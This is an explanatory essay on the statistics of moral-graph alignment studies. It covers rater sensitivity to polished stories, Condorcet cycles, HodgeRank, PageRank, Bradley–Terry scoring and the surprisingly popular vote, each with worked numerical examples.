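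### When good wording is part of understanding

Someone could object that expressing a value well is part of understanding it. A parent who can explain exactly what they watch for in a bored child probably knows more about boredom than one who can only say that curiosity is important. The moral graph relies on Charles Taylor's idea of epistemic gain, which involves getting clearer about what mattered all along. Raters should approve more of a story that makes this clear.

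Trusting familiar statements can be reasonable. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that when a source usually tells the truth, people's beliefs become more accurate if they believe a statement more after hearing it again. By similar reasoning, fluent explanations would deserve some extra trust if people who understand a subject usually explain it better than people who don't.

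GPT-4, however, has never raised a child by either value, and it can write fluently about someone moving from either one to the other. The quality of a generated story's prose is therefore very weak evidence of whether people who live by curiosity understand children better.

The objection is stronger when the better version contains a better reason. Researchers could separate reasons from polish by adding a third version of each story, in the same plain style but with one more relevant fact. For example, the narrator might say that they gave up their routines whenever they missed a day, but were still reading about astronomy six months later. This supports the claim that curiosity is sustainable, which the original story only asserts. If the plain version gets 60% approval, the added fact raises it to 72%, and polish alone raises it to 62%, raters are mostly responding to reasons. The opposite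 result would mean they are mostly responding to style.

Both directions need this treatment, because a writer can invent a supporting fact for any value. The guitar player could report that the pieces they practised every morning are the only ones they can still play. Raters who find both facts persuasive are right to weigh reasons, but the facts are still invented. If raters responded strongly to added reasons, that would show they pay attention to content, but only evidence from real lives could show whether routines or interests last longer.

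Reasons and polish are not always easy to separate. A good metaphor can draw attention to something a plain description misses, and so can a precise word, such as "obedience" where a parent had said "discipline". One practical rule is to ask readers what they learned from the eloquent version that they did not learn from the plain one. If they can state it as a claim, the researchers should add it to the plain version and test again. This rule would miss any understanding that people can convey only through a well-told story, and novelists would say that much of our understanding is of this kind.

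The values cards need the same check, since raters see them next to the story. Every line on the card for "inspiring discipline" uses the word "discipline" or "disciplined" without explaining what being disciplined involves. The curiosity card at least has an instruction to look for moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. People who live by discipline could probably add similar detail, such as noticing when keeping one small promise to themselves makes the next one easier. Researchers could ask them to improve the card before anyone compares it with curiosity. If approval of the move to curiosity then fell from 60% to 45%, many raters had been rejecting a poor description of discipline.

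## Cycles, and how pairwise ratings become a ranking

A company that trains a model on a moral graph has to know which value comes first when several apply to the same conversation, so an algorithm must turn the graph's arrows into a ranking. This works well only if the arrows are roughly consistent. In a cycle, raters judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, and no ranking can respect all three judgments. Cycles can appear even if every rater is thoughtful and isn't swayed by a well-told story.

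### How consistent raters produce a cycle

Suppose three raters have each settled on a ranking of three values from the parenting scenario.

| | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Curiosity | Family life | Discipline |
| Ben | Family life | Discipline | Curiosity |
| Chloe | Discipline | Curiosity | Family life |

Ana and Chloe put curiosity above family life, Ana and Ben put family life above discipline, and Ben and Chloe put discipline above curiosity. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and together the majorities form a loop. Such loops are called Condorcet cycles, after the mathematician who discovered them and who also showed when majorities are reliable.

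A rater with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps around a loop. If all raters are consistent and judge all three pairs, average approval around the loop therefore can't exceed two thirds. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this limit and gives an example in which a mixture of consistent rankings produces 60% support for every step. If 80% of raters approved of every step, disagreement among consistent raters couldn't explain it, but a habit of saying yes could, as could stories that persuade people in either direction.

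The same arithmetic weakens the idea of passing votes along a chain. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, written before the 500-person study, defends the idea with an example in which Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser still. The paper argues that Alice's vote could reasonably count for Carla's value too, because Alice has endorsed Betty's judgment in this area. But Alice has endorsed only one of Betty's values, and someone can admire how Betty handles a bored child without trusting her opinion of Carla's value.

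Majorities don't reliably carry over from one step to the next either. If 70% of raters judge B wiser than A and 70% judge C wiser than B, as few as 40% might agree with both judgments, and only those raters are certain to think C wiser than A. To guarantee that a majority thinks C wiser than A, the two percentages must add up to more than 150%, for example 76% each.

Cycles also matter for training language models. Developers often use a reward model, which gives every possible answer a single score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that such scores can represent the majority's preferences only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that if people's rankings vary randomly around a set of underlying strengths, cycles become nearly certain as the number of options grows, even with only three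 raters. Real raters may agree more than this model assumes. Still, 85 values make 3,570 pairs, and it would be surprising if raters who compared all of them produced no cycles.

### People whose own ratings form a cycle

Ana, Ben and Chloe are each consistent, but one person's judgments can also form a loop. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly larger prize and a slightly smaller chance of winning than the next. Some participants regularly chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose odds were nearly the same, but chose the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last.

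Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that even one person can run into Condorcet's problem when judging by several criteria. A parent might care about a child's enjoyment, closeness at home and results at school, and prefer whichever value does better on two of the three. If the three criteria rank the values as Ana, Ben and Chloe do, the parent's preferences form a cycle.

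Such people are hard to tell from those who sometimes slip, because most of us don't always answer the same question the same way. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticise the brain study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* for using an index that no model of choice supported to label people inconsistent. They reclassified the participants using two formal models that allow for varying answers.

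*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested models of this kind on the moral judgments of 28 people. Everyone's answers fitted both a model in which a person has one ranking and follows it at least half the time for each pair, and a model in which a person's ranking changes from moment to moment but is always consistent. A third model, which allowed few errors, fitted poorly. These results suggest that most people's moral judgments have some underlying order despite the noise, but the first two models allow many patterns of answers, and 28 people is a small sample.

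Stricter tests find less consistency. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), only about 26% of participants made all 75 decisions among seven lotteries as if they had one stable ranking. When the researchers merged each person's repeated choices and allowed ties, 49% of participants had transitive preferences, meaning that if they preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C.

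Some philosophers think that a person's judgements could form a cycle and still be correct. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin begin with a short period of agony and compare it with a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer, which seems worse. After many such steps we reach an extremely long mild headache. Each step made things worse, yet many people deny that the headache is worse than the agony. Temkin explains this by saying that which considerations matter depends on which two things we compare. Duration matters more between neighbouring pains, and intensity matters more between the extremes. If he is right, comparisons need not be transitive. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* quotes an argument that they must be, but that argument assumes that each option has a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives.

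*Intransitivity Is Invisible* replies to Temkin that moral intuitions are too noisy to reveal cycles in morality. If one person in a million thinks they see an alien spaceship among the clouds, reports of sightings can't tell us whether one in a billion really does. Likewise, a few real cycles would look the same as ordinary mistakes.

The 2024 paper's definition of wisdom allows cycles, though part of it seems to rule them out. If value B covers everything that mattered about A, and C covers everything that mattered about B, then C also covers A. But the definition also counts B as wiser when it clarifies what was really important about A, and what is important can change from one step to the next. For example, a parent might think curiosity wiser than discipline because it serves achievement better, and playfulness wiser than curiosity because it better serves the joy of exploring. If playfulness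 does nothing for achievement, the same parent could still think discipline wiser than playfulness.

### What a cycle in a moral graph could mean

A loop may be noise. When an arrow is based on eight approvals out of fifteen, a few more raters could reverse it, so researchers should collect more ratings for the weakest arrow in a loop before interpreting the loop.

A loop may also come from mixing contexts. Raters might prefer curiosity to discipline when motivation is the problem, family life to curiosity when the child is lonely, and discipline to family life when an exam is a week away. These judgments don't conflict, and the loop disappears when researchers rank the values separately for each context. Averaging can instead hide disorder. When Wasson and colleagues pooled language models' moral choices, they obtained consistent rankings that were missing from the separate sets.

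The Meaning Alignment Institute expected cycles to reveal groups that vote to protect their interests rather than for what is wise. It proposed deleting the arrows involved and leaving such disputes to another procedure. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise treat cycles as a sign of conflicts that one side must lose, and suggest handling them with separate personalised models or an ordinary vote.

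However, a conflict between two groups usually doesn't produce a cycle of majorities. Suppose 60 raters share one ranking and 40 share its exact opposite. The 60 win every comparison, so the graph has no cycles, even though the groups disagree on every pair. In the institute's original proposal, each vote was its own arrow, so two opposed votes made a cycle. If an arrow requires a majority, researchers would find this conflict in the split votes on single arrows. A cycle of majorities needs at least three groups, or different people rating different pairs. It is quite possible for different people to rate different pairs in a moral graph, because the software matches stories to raters.

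### The report of one small cycle

Klingefjord and colleagues write that their participants built a coherent graph with "only one small cycle". The researchers ignored that cycle's arrows when computing the ranking. For several reasons, the graph's coherence is weaker evidence than it seems that Americans share a sense of which values are wiser.

The graph had very few places where a cycle could occur. Connecting 85 values without any loops takes 84 arrows, so if the graph is in one piece, only 16 of its 100 arrows close a loop. A loop of $k$ arrows is a cycle only if all of them point the same way round. If coin tosses decided the directions, the probability would be

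$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{1-k},$$

which is 25% for three arrows and about 3% for six. If the 16 extra arrows each closed a triangle, coin tosses would produce about four cycles among those triangles. If they each closed a loop of six, the average would be half a cycle. One cycle is within this range. Raters were surely not tossing coins, given that they disagreed seriously about the direction of only 2 of 71 possible arrows, but the number of cycles can't show it.

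The researchers may also have excluded cycles while building the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 write-up says that it didn't make arrows "where there would be loops in the graph". The 2024 paper instead describes finding a cycle and ignoring it. If the earlier rule applied to the published graph, the shortage of cycles is a result of the software and isn't evidence about the raters.

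Another problem is that GPT-4 chose which value came second in each story. A rater who disagreed could stop an arrow from appearing but could not reverse it without a story in the other direction. If GPT-4 had a consistent ranking and always proposed moves up that ranking, the proposed arrows would contain no cycle, and deleting some of them could not create one. The graph would then have no cycles even if raters approved of stories at random. Reversed stories would help here too, since they would let raters reverse GPT-4's ordering.

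Finally, the study hardly tested whether individuals are consistent. Checking whether a person's judgments form a cycle requires that person's view of all three pairs among the same three values. Each participant rated three stories, which would be just enough, but the software chose the stories for their similarity to the participant's own value, not to cover all three pairs. Klingefjord and colleagues say transitivity seems to hold for at least one step, citing the survey in which 89% of participants called their value's position fair. But that survey didn't ask anyone to compare the two neighbouring values directly.

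For a direct test, new raters could take every chain from A to B to C in the graph and read a story about a person who moves straight from A to C. Twenty chains with 50 raters each would take only 1,000 ratings, fewer than the original study could have collected. If raters approved of the long moves about as often as the short ones, that would give some support to passing votes along a chain.

### Measuring how cyclic the ratings are

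Counting cycles treats a loop of near-ties the same as a loop of landslides. Jiang and colleagues offer a better measure, known as HodgeRank. It starts from the margin $Y_{ij}$, the share of raters who think value $j$ wiser than value $i$ minus the share who think the opposite. It then gives each value a score $s$ so that differences in score come as close as possible to the margins, by minimising

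$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(s_j - s_i - Y_{ij})^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of people who compared the pair. Whatever the scores can't reproduce is the inconsistent part of the ratings.

Suppose equal numbers of raters compare each of three pairs. They favour B over A by 70% to 30%, C over B by 70% to 30%, and A over C by 55% to 45%. The margins are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. If a ranking explained them completely, they would add up to zero, because going from A to B to C and back to A returns to the starting score. HodgeRank divides the 0.9 equally among the three margins, so 0.3 of each is cyclic.

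| Step | Margin | Part that a ranking explains | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B→C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C→A | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The cyclic share of the squared total is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.3^2}{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.27}{0.33} \approx 82\%.$$

The scores put C first, B second and A last. Anyone who saw only this ranking would think C had clearly won, although 55% of raters judged A wiser than C. If raters had instead favoured C over A by a margin of 0.7, the cyclic share would be 0.4% and the same ranking would be a fair summary.

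The location of the inconsistency also matters. Jiang and colleagues explain that if it is mostly within triangles, the order of closely ranked values is unreliable but the order of distant ones may still hold. Inconsistency around longer loops is more serious because it affects the whole ranking. In their example, every triangle is consistent but a loop of six is not, so checking triangles alone would miss the problem. This is a danger in sparse graphs, where many loops may contain no triangles.

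Sparseness also limits how much inconsistency HodgeRank can detect. When 84 arrows connect 85 values without a loop, a ranking can fit any margins on them perfectly. Inconsistency can appear only in the loops created by the 16 additional arrows, so a low cyclic share would be weak evidence that the ratings are consistent.

Condorcet cycles are a normal result of honest disagreement, so a high cyclic share doesn't mean that raters made mistakes. A developer could respond by not choosing a single winner. Liu and colleagues analyse a training method that compares answers in pairs and can produce a mixture of them when none beats all the others. For the triangle above, it would use A and C four ninths of the time each and B one ninth, because no single value has a positive average margin against this mixture. Users might find it strange that a model's values varied at random, but the developer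 would not be presenting C as the agreed winner.

### PageRank and the return of popularity

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked their values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders designed to rank web pages by the links between them. In a moral graph, a value gets a high score if arrows reach it from other values with high scores. The 2024 paper doesn't give a formula, but the standard one is

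$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{L(u)},$$

where $N$ is the number of values, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving value $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing arrows normally shares its score equally among all the values.

PageRank can place a rare value above a common one. Suppose a graph of five values has arrows from discipline, rewards and praise to curiosity, and one arrow from curiosity to patience. Patience receives only one arrow, but it comes from a high-scoring value, so patience ranks first.

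Now suppose nobody rated the move from curiosity to patience, but raters approved of a move from praise to patience. The other arrows are unchanged.

| Value | With curiosity→patience | With praise→patience instead |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline, rewards and praise (each) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Curiosity | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Patience | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Curiosity now has more than twice the score of patience, although no rater has compared the two. It leads because it receives three arrows and patience receives one. Popular values tend to receive more arrows because the software's matching sends them more raters. Popularity can therefore still affect the ranking even if it doesn't influence any rater.

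Merging similar cards matters for the same reason. If the software split discipline into separate cards for routines, role models and firm rules, and raters preferred curiosity to each, curiosity would gain two more arrows from what is essentially one judgment.

PageRank also does not reveal cycles. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) notes that PageRank produces only a ranking, whereas HodgeRank also measures inconsistency. Suppose raters judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than both C and a fourth value, D. PageRank puts A first, B second and C third, which contradicts the first two judgments.

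### What "Informed Autonomy" can show

The main evidence that PageRank brings out expertise is that "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose under PageRank but slipped in the vote count. If this value were simply the most popular, we would expect it to do well in the vote count too, so the contrast is some evidence that the chain of ratings added information.

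But the 60 interviews with these participants covered 20 distinct values. If the study's 85 values were divided evenly among the three scenarios, the abortion scenario had about 28. A value drawn at random would then have a 70% chance of being one these participants had expressed, so finding one of their values at the top would be unremarkable. The result is more interesting because the top value was the group's most common one, but we need to know how common it was among everyone else. If it was common among them too, it may have had more cards like it and more arrows, as curiosity did in the example.

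A better test would follow all 20 values and compare their average rise with that of values that received a similar number of arrows but came from participants without this experience. Researchers could also add the ratings in many random orders to see whether the rise depends on who took part first. They could then repeat the test in the parenting scenario with people who have raised a ten-year-old. Success in both scenarios would be much better evidence than the path of one value.

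### Bradley–Terry scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which would be a natural alternative to PageRank. It gives each value a score and assumes that

$$P(\text{B judged wiser than A}) = \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}.$$

Bradley–Terry ranks values by the scores that best fit the ratings. A value's score depends on how well it does against its rivals, and extra comparisons mostly make the score more precise. Suppose 90% of raters judge patience wiser than praise, and 70% judge curiosity wiser than praise. PageRank ignores these percentages once both arrows exist. Bradley–Terry puts patience first and predicts that 79% of raters would judge it wiser than curiosity. This prediction may be wrong, but researchers can check it by asking raters to compare the two directly.

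Bradley–Terry has the same difficulty with cycles as PageRank. In the triangle with margins of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, it also ranks C first and predicts that 60% of raters would judge C wiser than A, although only 45% did. Researchers would notice the problem only if they compared the predictions with the ratings.

The model can also estimate how groups differ. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* applied a version of it to British and American respondents' comparisons of pairs of moral violations, and estimated how much weight people of different politics gave to each kind of violation. In a moral graph, the same approach could produce separate scores from people who already hold a value and people who don't, which would keep the own-value effect out of the ranking.

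The 2024 ratings are poorly suited to the Bradley–Terry model, because a "no" to the move from discipline to curiosity isn't a vote for discipline. Raters would have to choose between the two values, or judge the move in both directions. Even then, the model would rank values only by what raters think, whereas the surprisingly popular vote also uses what they expect others to think.

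## The surprisingly popular vote

When researchers ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes. They know it is a large, historic city in the state and guess that it is the capital. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they often know that most people get this wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge to recover the right answer without identifying the informed raters.

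Each rater answers the question and also estimates how many other raters will say yes, which is called a meta-prediction. The surprisingly popular vote picks the answer that gets a larger share of the votes than raters predicted on average. When the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, yes voters expect almost everyone to agree with them, and no voters expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a higher share of yes votes than there actually is, so "no" wins. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) reports that when Prelec's team asked whether Seattle is the capital of Washington, 68% of people said yes but the average prediction was 89%.

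In a moral graph, the same rule could let a value win against the majority without crediting it for being rare. The value would only need more approval than raters expected.

### A worked model

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with a simple model of the Philadelphia question. Given what everybody knows about the city, the odds that it is the capital are 7 to 5. If it were the capital, 20 in 21 people would vote yes, and if it were not, 2 in 3 would. Raters know all these numbers but not whether Philadelphia is the capital.

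Each rater treats their own vote as a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter thinks the probability that Philadelphia is the capital is

$$\frac{\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\times\frac{2}{3}}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The same calculation gives a no voter a probability of 1/6. To predict the vote, raters weigh the two cases by these probabilities:

$$\text{yes voter: } \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac{6}{7}, \qquad \text{no voter: } \frac{1}{6}\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac{5}{7}.$$

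Philadelphia is not the capital, so two thirds of the raters vote yes. The mean prediction is

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{6}{7}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{5}{7}=\frac{17}{21}\approx 81\%,$$

well above the actual 67%, and "no" wins.

We can also think of the rule as a vote with an unusual threshold. If yes voters predict a share $m_Y$ of yes votes and no voters predict $m_N$, then "yes" wins only if its actual share exceeds

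$$\frac{m_N}{1-m_Y+m_N}.$$

For Philadelphia, "yes" needs more than 5/6 of the votes (83%) to win, compared with more than 50% in a majority vote. With fifteen of these ideal raters, about as many as the 2024 moral graph study had for each arrow, "yes" would need 13 votes. "No" would win about 92% of the time, whereas a majority vote would choose "yes" about 91% of the time.

### Why votes and confidence are not enough

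An alternative is to ask raters how sure they are and give confident votes more weight. This didn't help when real people answered the Philadelphia question, because those on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also show that it can fail with ideal raters. They compare the Philadelphia question with a model of another question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

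| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds that "yes" is right | 7 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Yes votes if "yes" is right | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if "no" is right | 67% | 17% |
| **Right answer** | **No** | **Yes** |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Mean predicted yes votes | 81% | 42% |

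The two questions have identical votes and confidence but different right answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that, for any votes and confidence we observe, we can construct a model in which any of the possible answers is right. We can use the predictions to tell the two questions apart because they contain information about how people would have voted if the other answer had been right.

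Confidence is more useful when the same people answer many questions. *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) had 376 people judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims. Majority votes were right about 70% of the time and averaged probabilities about 75%. Accuracy rose to about 82% when the researchers used 600 claims with known answers to correct for each person's habits, such as overconfidence. A statistical model that estimated these habits without an answer key did about as well, but it also had many judgments from each person, and a moral graph with three stories per rater has far too few.

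### The theorem and its assumptions

For yes-or-no questions, Prelec and colleagues prove that raters' average prediction always underestimates the vote for the right answer. An answer gets a larger share of the vote if it is right than if it is wrong, because raters' evidence depends on the truth. Raters who are unsure whether the answer is right predict a share between those two. When the answer is right, its actual share is the higher of the two, so the average prediction is too low.

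The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Raters start from the same prior odds, which reflect what everybody knows.
- They know how the vote would divide if each answer were right.
- Their votes depend on which answer is right, and given that answer, each rater's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- They consider both possibilities when they predict the vote.
- There are infinitely many raters, and not all of them vote for the right answer.

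Real raters can depart from this ideal without ruining the result. Suppose they predict the vote only for the case they think more likely. People who are right then predict the vote accurately, while people who are wrong underestimate support for the right answer, so the average prediction of that support is still too low. Raters who find the task too hard may say 50%. If everybody did this, the rule would become an ordinary majority vote.

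The surprisingly popular rule can go wrong when only some raters share a piece of evidence. If a third of them have read the same misleading article and the others have never heard of it, the readers' extra votes will look like surprising support for the article's claim. Evidence that everybody shares doesn't cause this problem, because it is part of the prior. If nearly all the available evidence is misleading, the rule can only select the answer that best fits that evidence. Moral questions may not meet the rule's assumptions at all, since people disagree about whether such questions have right answers for votes to depend on.

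### Tests on factual questions

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Students judged statements about state capitals, online workers answered trivia questions, dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions from photographs, and art professionals and students guessed whether artworks cost more than $30,000. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where the researchers had measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

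The improvement was largest for state capitals, at 48%. Every statement named the most populous city in a state as its capital, so these questions were particularly likely to mislead people in the way the rule can correct. The improvement was only 14% for trivia. The online workers' average predictions were between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. The rule rarely overturns a majority when predictions are this close to an even split. Moral graph studies also recruit online, so they could have the same problem.

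The paper's supplement gives the average predictions of people on each side. Putting these averages into the threshold formula shows roughly how many votes an answer needed in each study.

| Study and answer | Predicted share, by people who chose this answer | Predicted share, by everyone else | Share needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, "true" | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| Trivia, "true" | 59% | 45% | 52% |
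| Skin lesions, "malignant" | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Art professionals, "expensive" | 53% | 14% | 23% |
| Students judging art, "expensive" | 46% | 22% | 29% |

These are averages, and the threshold for a single question could be quite different, but they fit the results well. In the trivia study, the rule was almost a majority vote. In the art studies, Prelec and colleagues report that the rule lowered the threshold for calling a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

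The lower threshold helped because expensive art is rare. People reasonably guess that an unfamiliar painting is cheap, and a majority vote then counts this shared knowledge once for each person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. In a moral graph, raters who approve of curiosity because they know it is fashionable would also expect others to approve, so the rule would require more votes for curiosity.

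### Games and elections

All these questions had answers that somebody could have known. The rule has done less well at predicting future events, which is harder. Lee and colleagues asked 100 online workers each week to predict that week's games in the National Football League (NFL), and applied the rule to those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", 18 people on average. They first reported that it predicted 174 of 256 games correctly, slightly more than the 172.5 for a majority vote (with ties counted as half). Lee, Danileiko and Vi corrected the rule's figure to 170 in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*, because of a coding error.

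One game shows how a small difference can overturn a large majority. Only 22% of the self-described experts expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the mean prediction of that share was 20%, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost. No week had more than 33 such experts, so each vote counted for at least three percentage points, and one fewer vote for the Browns would probably have reversed the rule's pick. The raters were also poor at predicting each other. Among the self-described experts, the correlation between predicted and actual agreement was only about 0.3.

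*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies, on football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games.

| Raters | Events | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, football | 216 | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students with the best scores on a football quiz | 216 | 59.0% | 60.2% |
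| Online workers, elections | 110 | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Online workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 110 | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Online workers with the best scores on a politics quiz | 110 | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball fans, basketball | 465 | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better than a majority vote among people who had shown that they knew the subject. The largest gain was 3.5 races out of 110, among workers who did well on the politics quiz. Among workers who only claimed to be experts on politics, the rule got six more races wrong than a majority vote. This is discouraging for moral graphs, because researchers could easily ask people how wise they are but have no quiz with agreed answers to test their wisdom.

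The rule can find an informed minority only if one exists. Somebody in a large crowd knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody knows who will win on Sunday. Wisdom about a bored child seems more like knowing the capital if some parents have learned things that others haven't, and more like predicting the winner if people just have different hunches.

### Giving informed raters more weight

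Other methods use meta-predictions to decide how much each rater should count. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, ask people for the probability that a statement is true and for their estimate of the average probability that others will give. If rater $i$ gives a probability $P_i$ and predicts an average of $M_i$, the rater's weight is

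$$w_i=\frac{|P_i-M_i|}{\sum_j |P_j-M_j|}.$$

The idea is that people with good private evidence know they have moved far from what everybody else believes. Suppose one rater gives a probability of 90% and expects the others to average 40%, while two more raters each give 40% and expect 45%. The first rater's gap is 50 points and the other two have gaps of 5, so the first gets ten times the weight of each of them. The weighted average is 82%, while the simple average is 57%.

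Martinie and colleagues tested this on 500 true-or-false science statements with 459 participants. They also moved the weighted averages closer to 0% or 100%, because averages tend to be too cautious. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the adjusted weighted averages were 6.6 points better than simple averages and 6.2 points better than simple averages adjusted the same way.

Related methods address other parts of the problem. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* proposes weights that stop an average from overcounting information raters share, and *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* explores how meta-predictions could identify experts on a single question. In *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, McCoy (2018) applies a statistical model across several questions to estimate each person's expertise.

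The weights of Martinie and colleagues are risky for wisdom ratings because they give more influence to anyone who is sure of something and believes that others disagree, which describes a fanatic as well as an expert. The people who think most highly of their own morals might get the most weight. On science questions, researchers can check whether such people are right. In the ordinary surprisingly popular vote, a fanatic has only one vote and one prediction.

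### From single questions to rankings

With more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than raters predicted. For this case Prelec and colleagues give each answer $k$ a score,

$$V(k)=f(k)\sum_i \frac{g(i\mid k)}{g(k\mid i)},$$

where $f(k)$ is the share of raters who choose $k$, and $g(i\mid k)$ is the share that these raters expect answer $i$ to get. The highest score wins. In the Philadelphia model, "no" scores 2 and "yes" scores 0.8. The theorem now also requires that people who choose an answer think it more probable than people who choose another answer do.

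The answer can also be a ranking, but even four values have 24 possible rankings, too many for a rater to sensibly predict the share of votes for each. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues therefore apply the rule separately to each pair of options in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2026), the journal version of a 2021 paper with the same title. In their example, 40% of voters put option $a$ above option $b$ if that is the true order, and 30% do if it is not. A majority prefers $b$ either way. But when $a$ is better, voters predict on average that 34% will prefer $a$, and the actual share is higher, at 40%, so $a$ wins. Since the method decides each pair separately, the results can still form a cycle.

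Hosseini and colleagues tested their method with 720 online workers, who compared sets of four countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. In the fullest version, people ranked the four options and predicted the most common ranking. The votes alone and the predictions alone were each about as inaccurate as random guesses. Combining them gave much more accurate results, and in the fullest version the method outperformed six conventional voting rules that had three times as many votes.

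These workers predicted an order instead of percentages, so the researchers had to convert each order into numbers. They tuned the conversion on 15 questions whose answers they knew. Nobody could tune it that way for moral values, where no answers are known. Asking for percentages on one pair at a time avoids the conversion, though people find percentages harder to give.

*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) introduces a public dataset from the same line of work. It contains 12,384 responses from 1,152 people on the same three subjects, and the first 720 participants appear to be those from the earlier study. Some people saw four options at a time and others saw five, and the dataset covers nine combinations of votes and predictions. The researchers used these partial answers to reconstruct a full ranking of the 50 or 36 items in each subject. They measured success with Kendall's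 tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

When people ranked four options and predicted the most common ranking, using their predictions raised the average tau from 0.40 to 0.62 under Maximin, a voting rule that scores each option by its worst head-to-head result. With five options, when people picked their top three and predicted a full ranking, tau rose from 0.41 to 0.92. But when people named only their own top choice and the one they expected to be most popular, tau fell slightly under Maximin, from 0.41 to 0.38 with four options and from 0.40 to 0.38 with five. The method therefore seems to need fairly detailed predictions. *SP-Rank* also assumes that every question has one true ranking, which is easy to accept for box-office earnings.

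### Asking about a single transition

In a moral graph study, a rater would read a transition story and the two values cards as before, then answer two questions:

> Did the person in this story become wiser? (Yes or no)
>
> Imagine that 100 other participants read the same story. How many of them will say that the person became wiser?

The table shows invented results for two transitions.

| | Discipline→curiosity | Curiosity→patience |
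|---|---|---|
| Raters who say yes | 70% | 40% |
| Mean prediction by those who say yes | 85% | 35% |
| Mean prediction by those who say no | 75% | 20% |
| Mean prediction overall | 82% | 26% |
| Majority vote | Arrow | No arrow |
| Surprisingly popular vote | No arrow | Arrow |

Curiosity loses its arrow because it received less approval than raters expected. This doesn't mean discipline is wiser, since raters can reject the move between the two values in both directions. Patience gains an arrow even though most raters rejected it.

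The second question can also correct for yes-saying. Suppose that 30% of raters always say yes. Of the others, 70% approve if the new value is wiser and 40% approve if it is not. Total approval is 79% in the first case and 58% in the second, so a majority approves either way. If raters know about the habit, they predict approval between these two figures. With even prior odds, their mean prediction when the new value is not wiser is about 68%. Actual approval is below that, at 58%, so the arrow is rightly removed.

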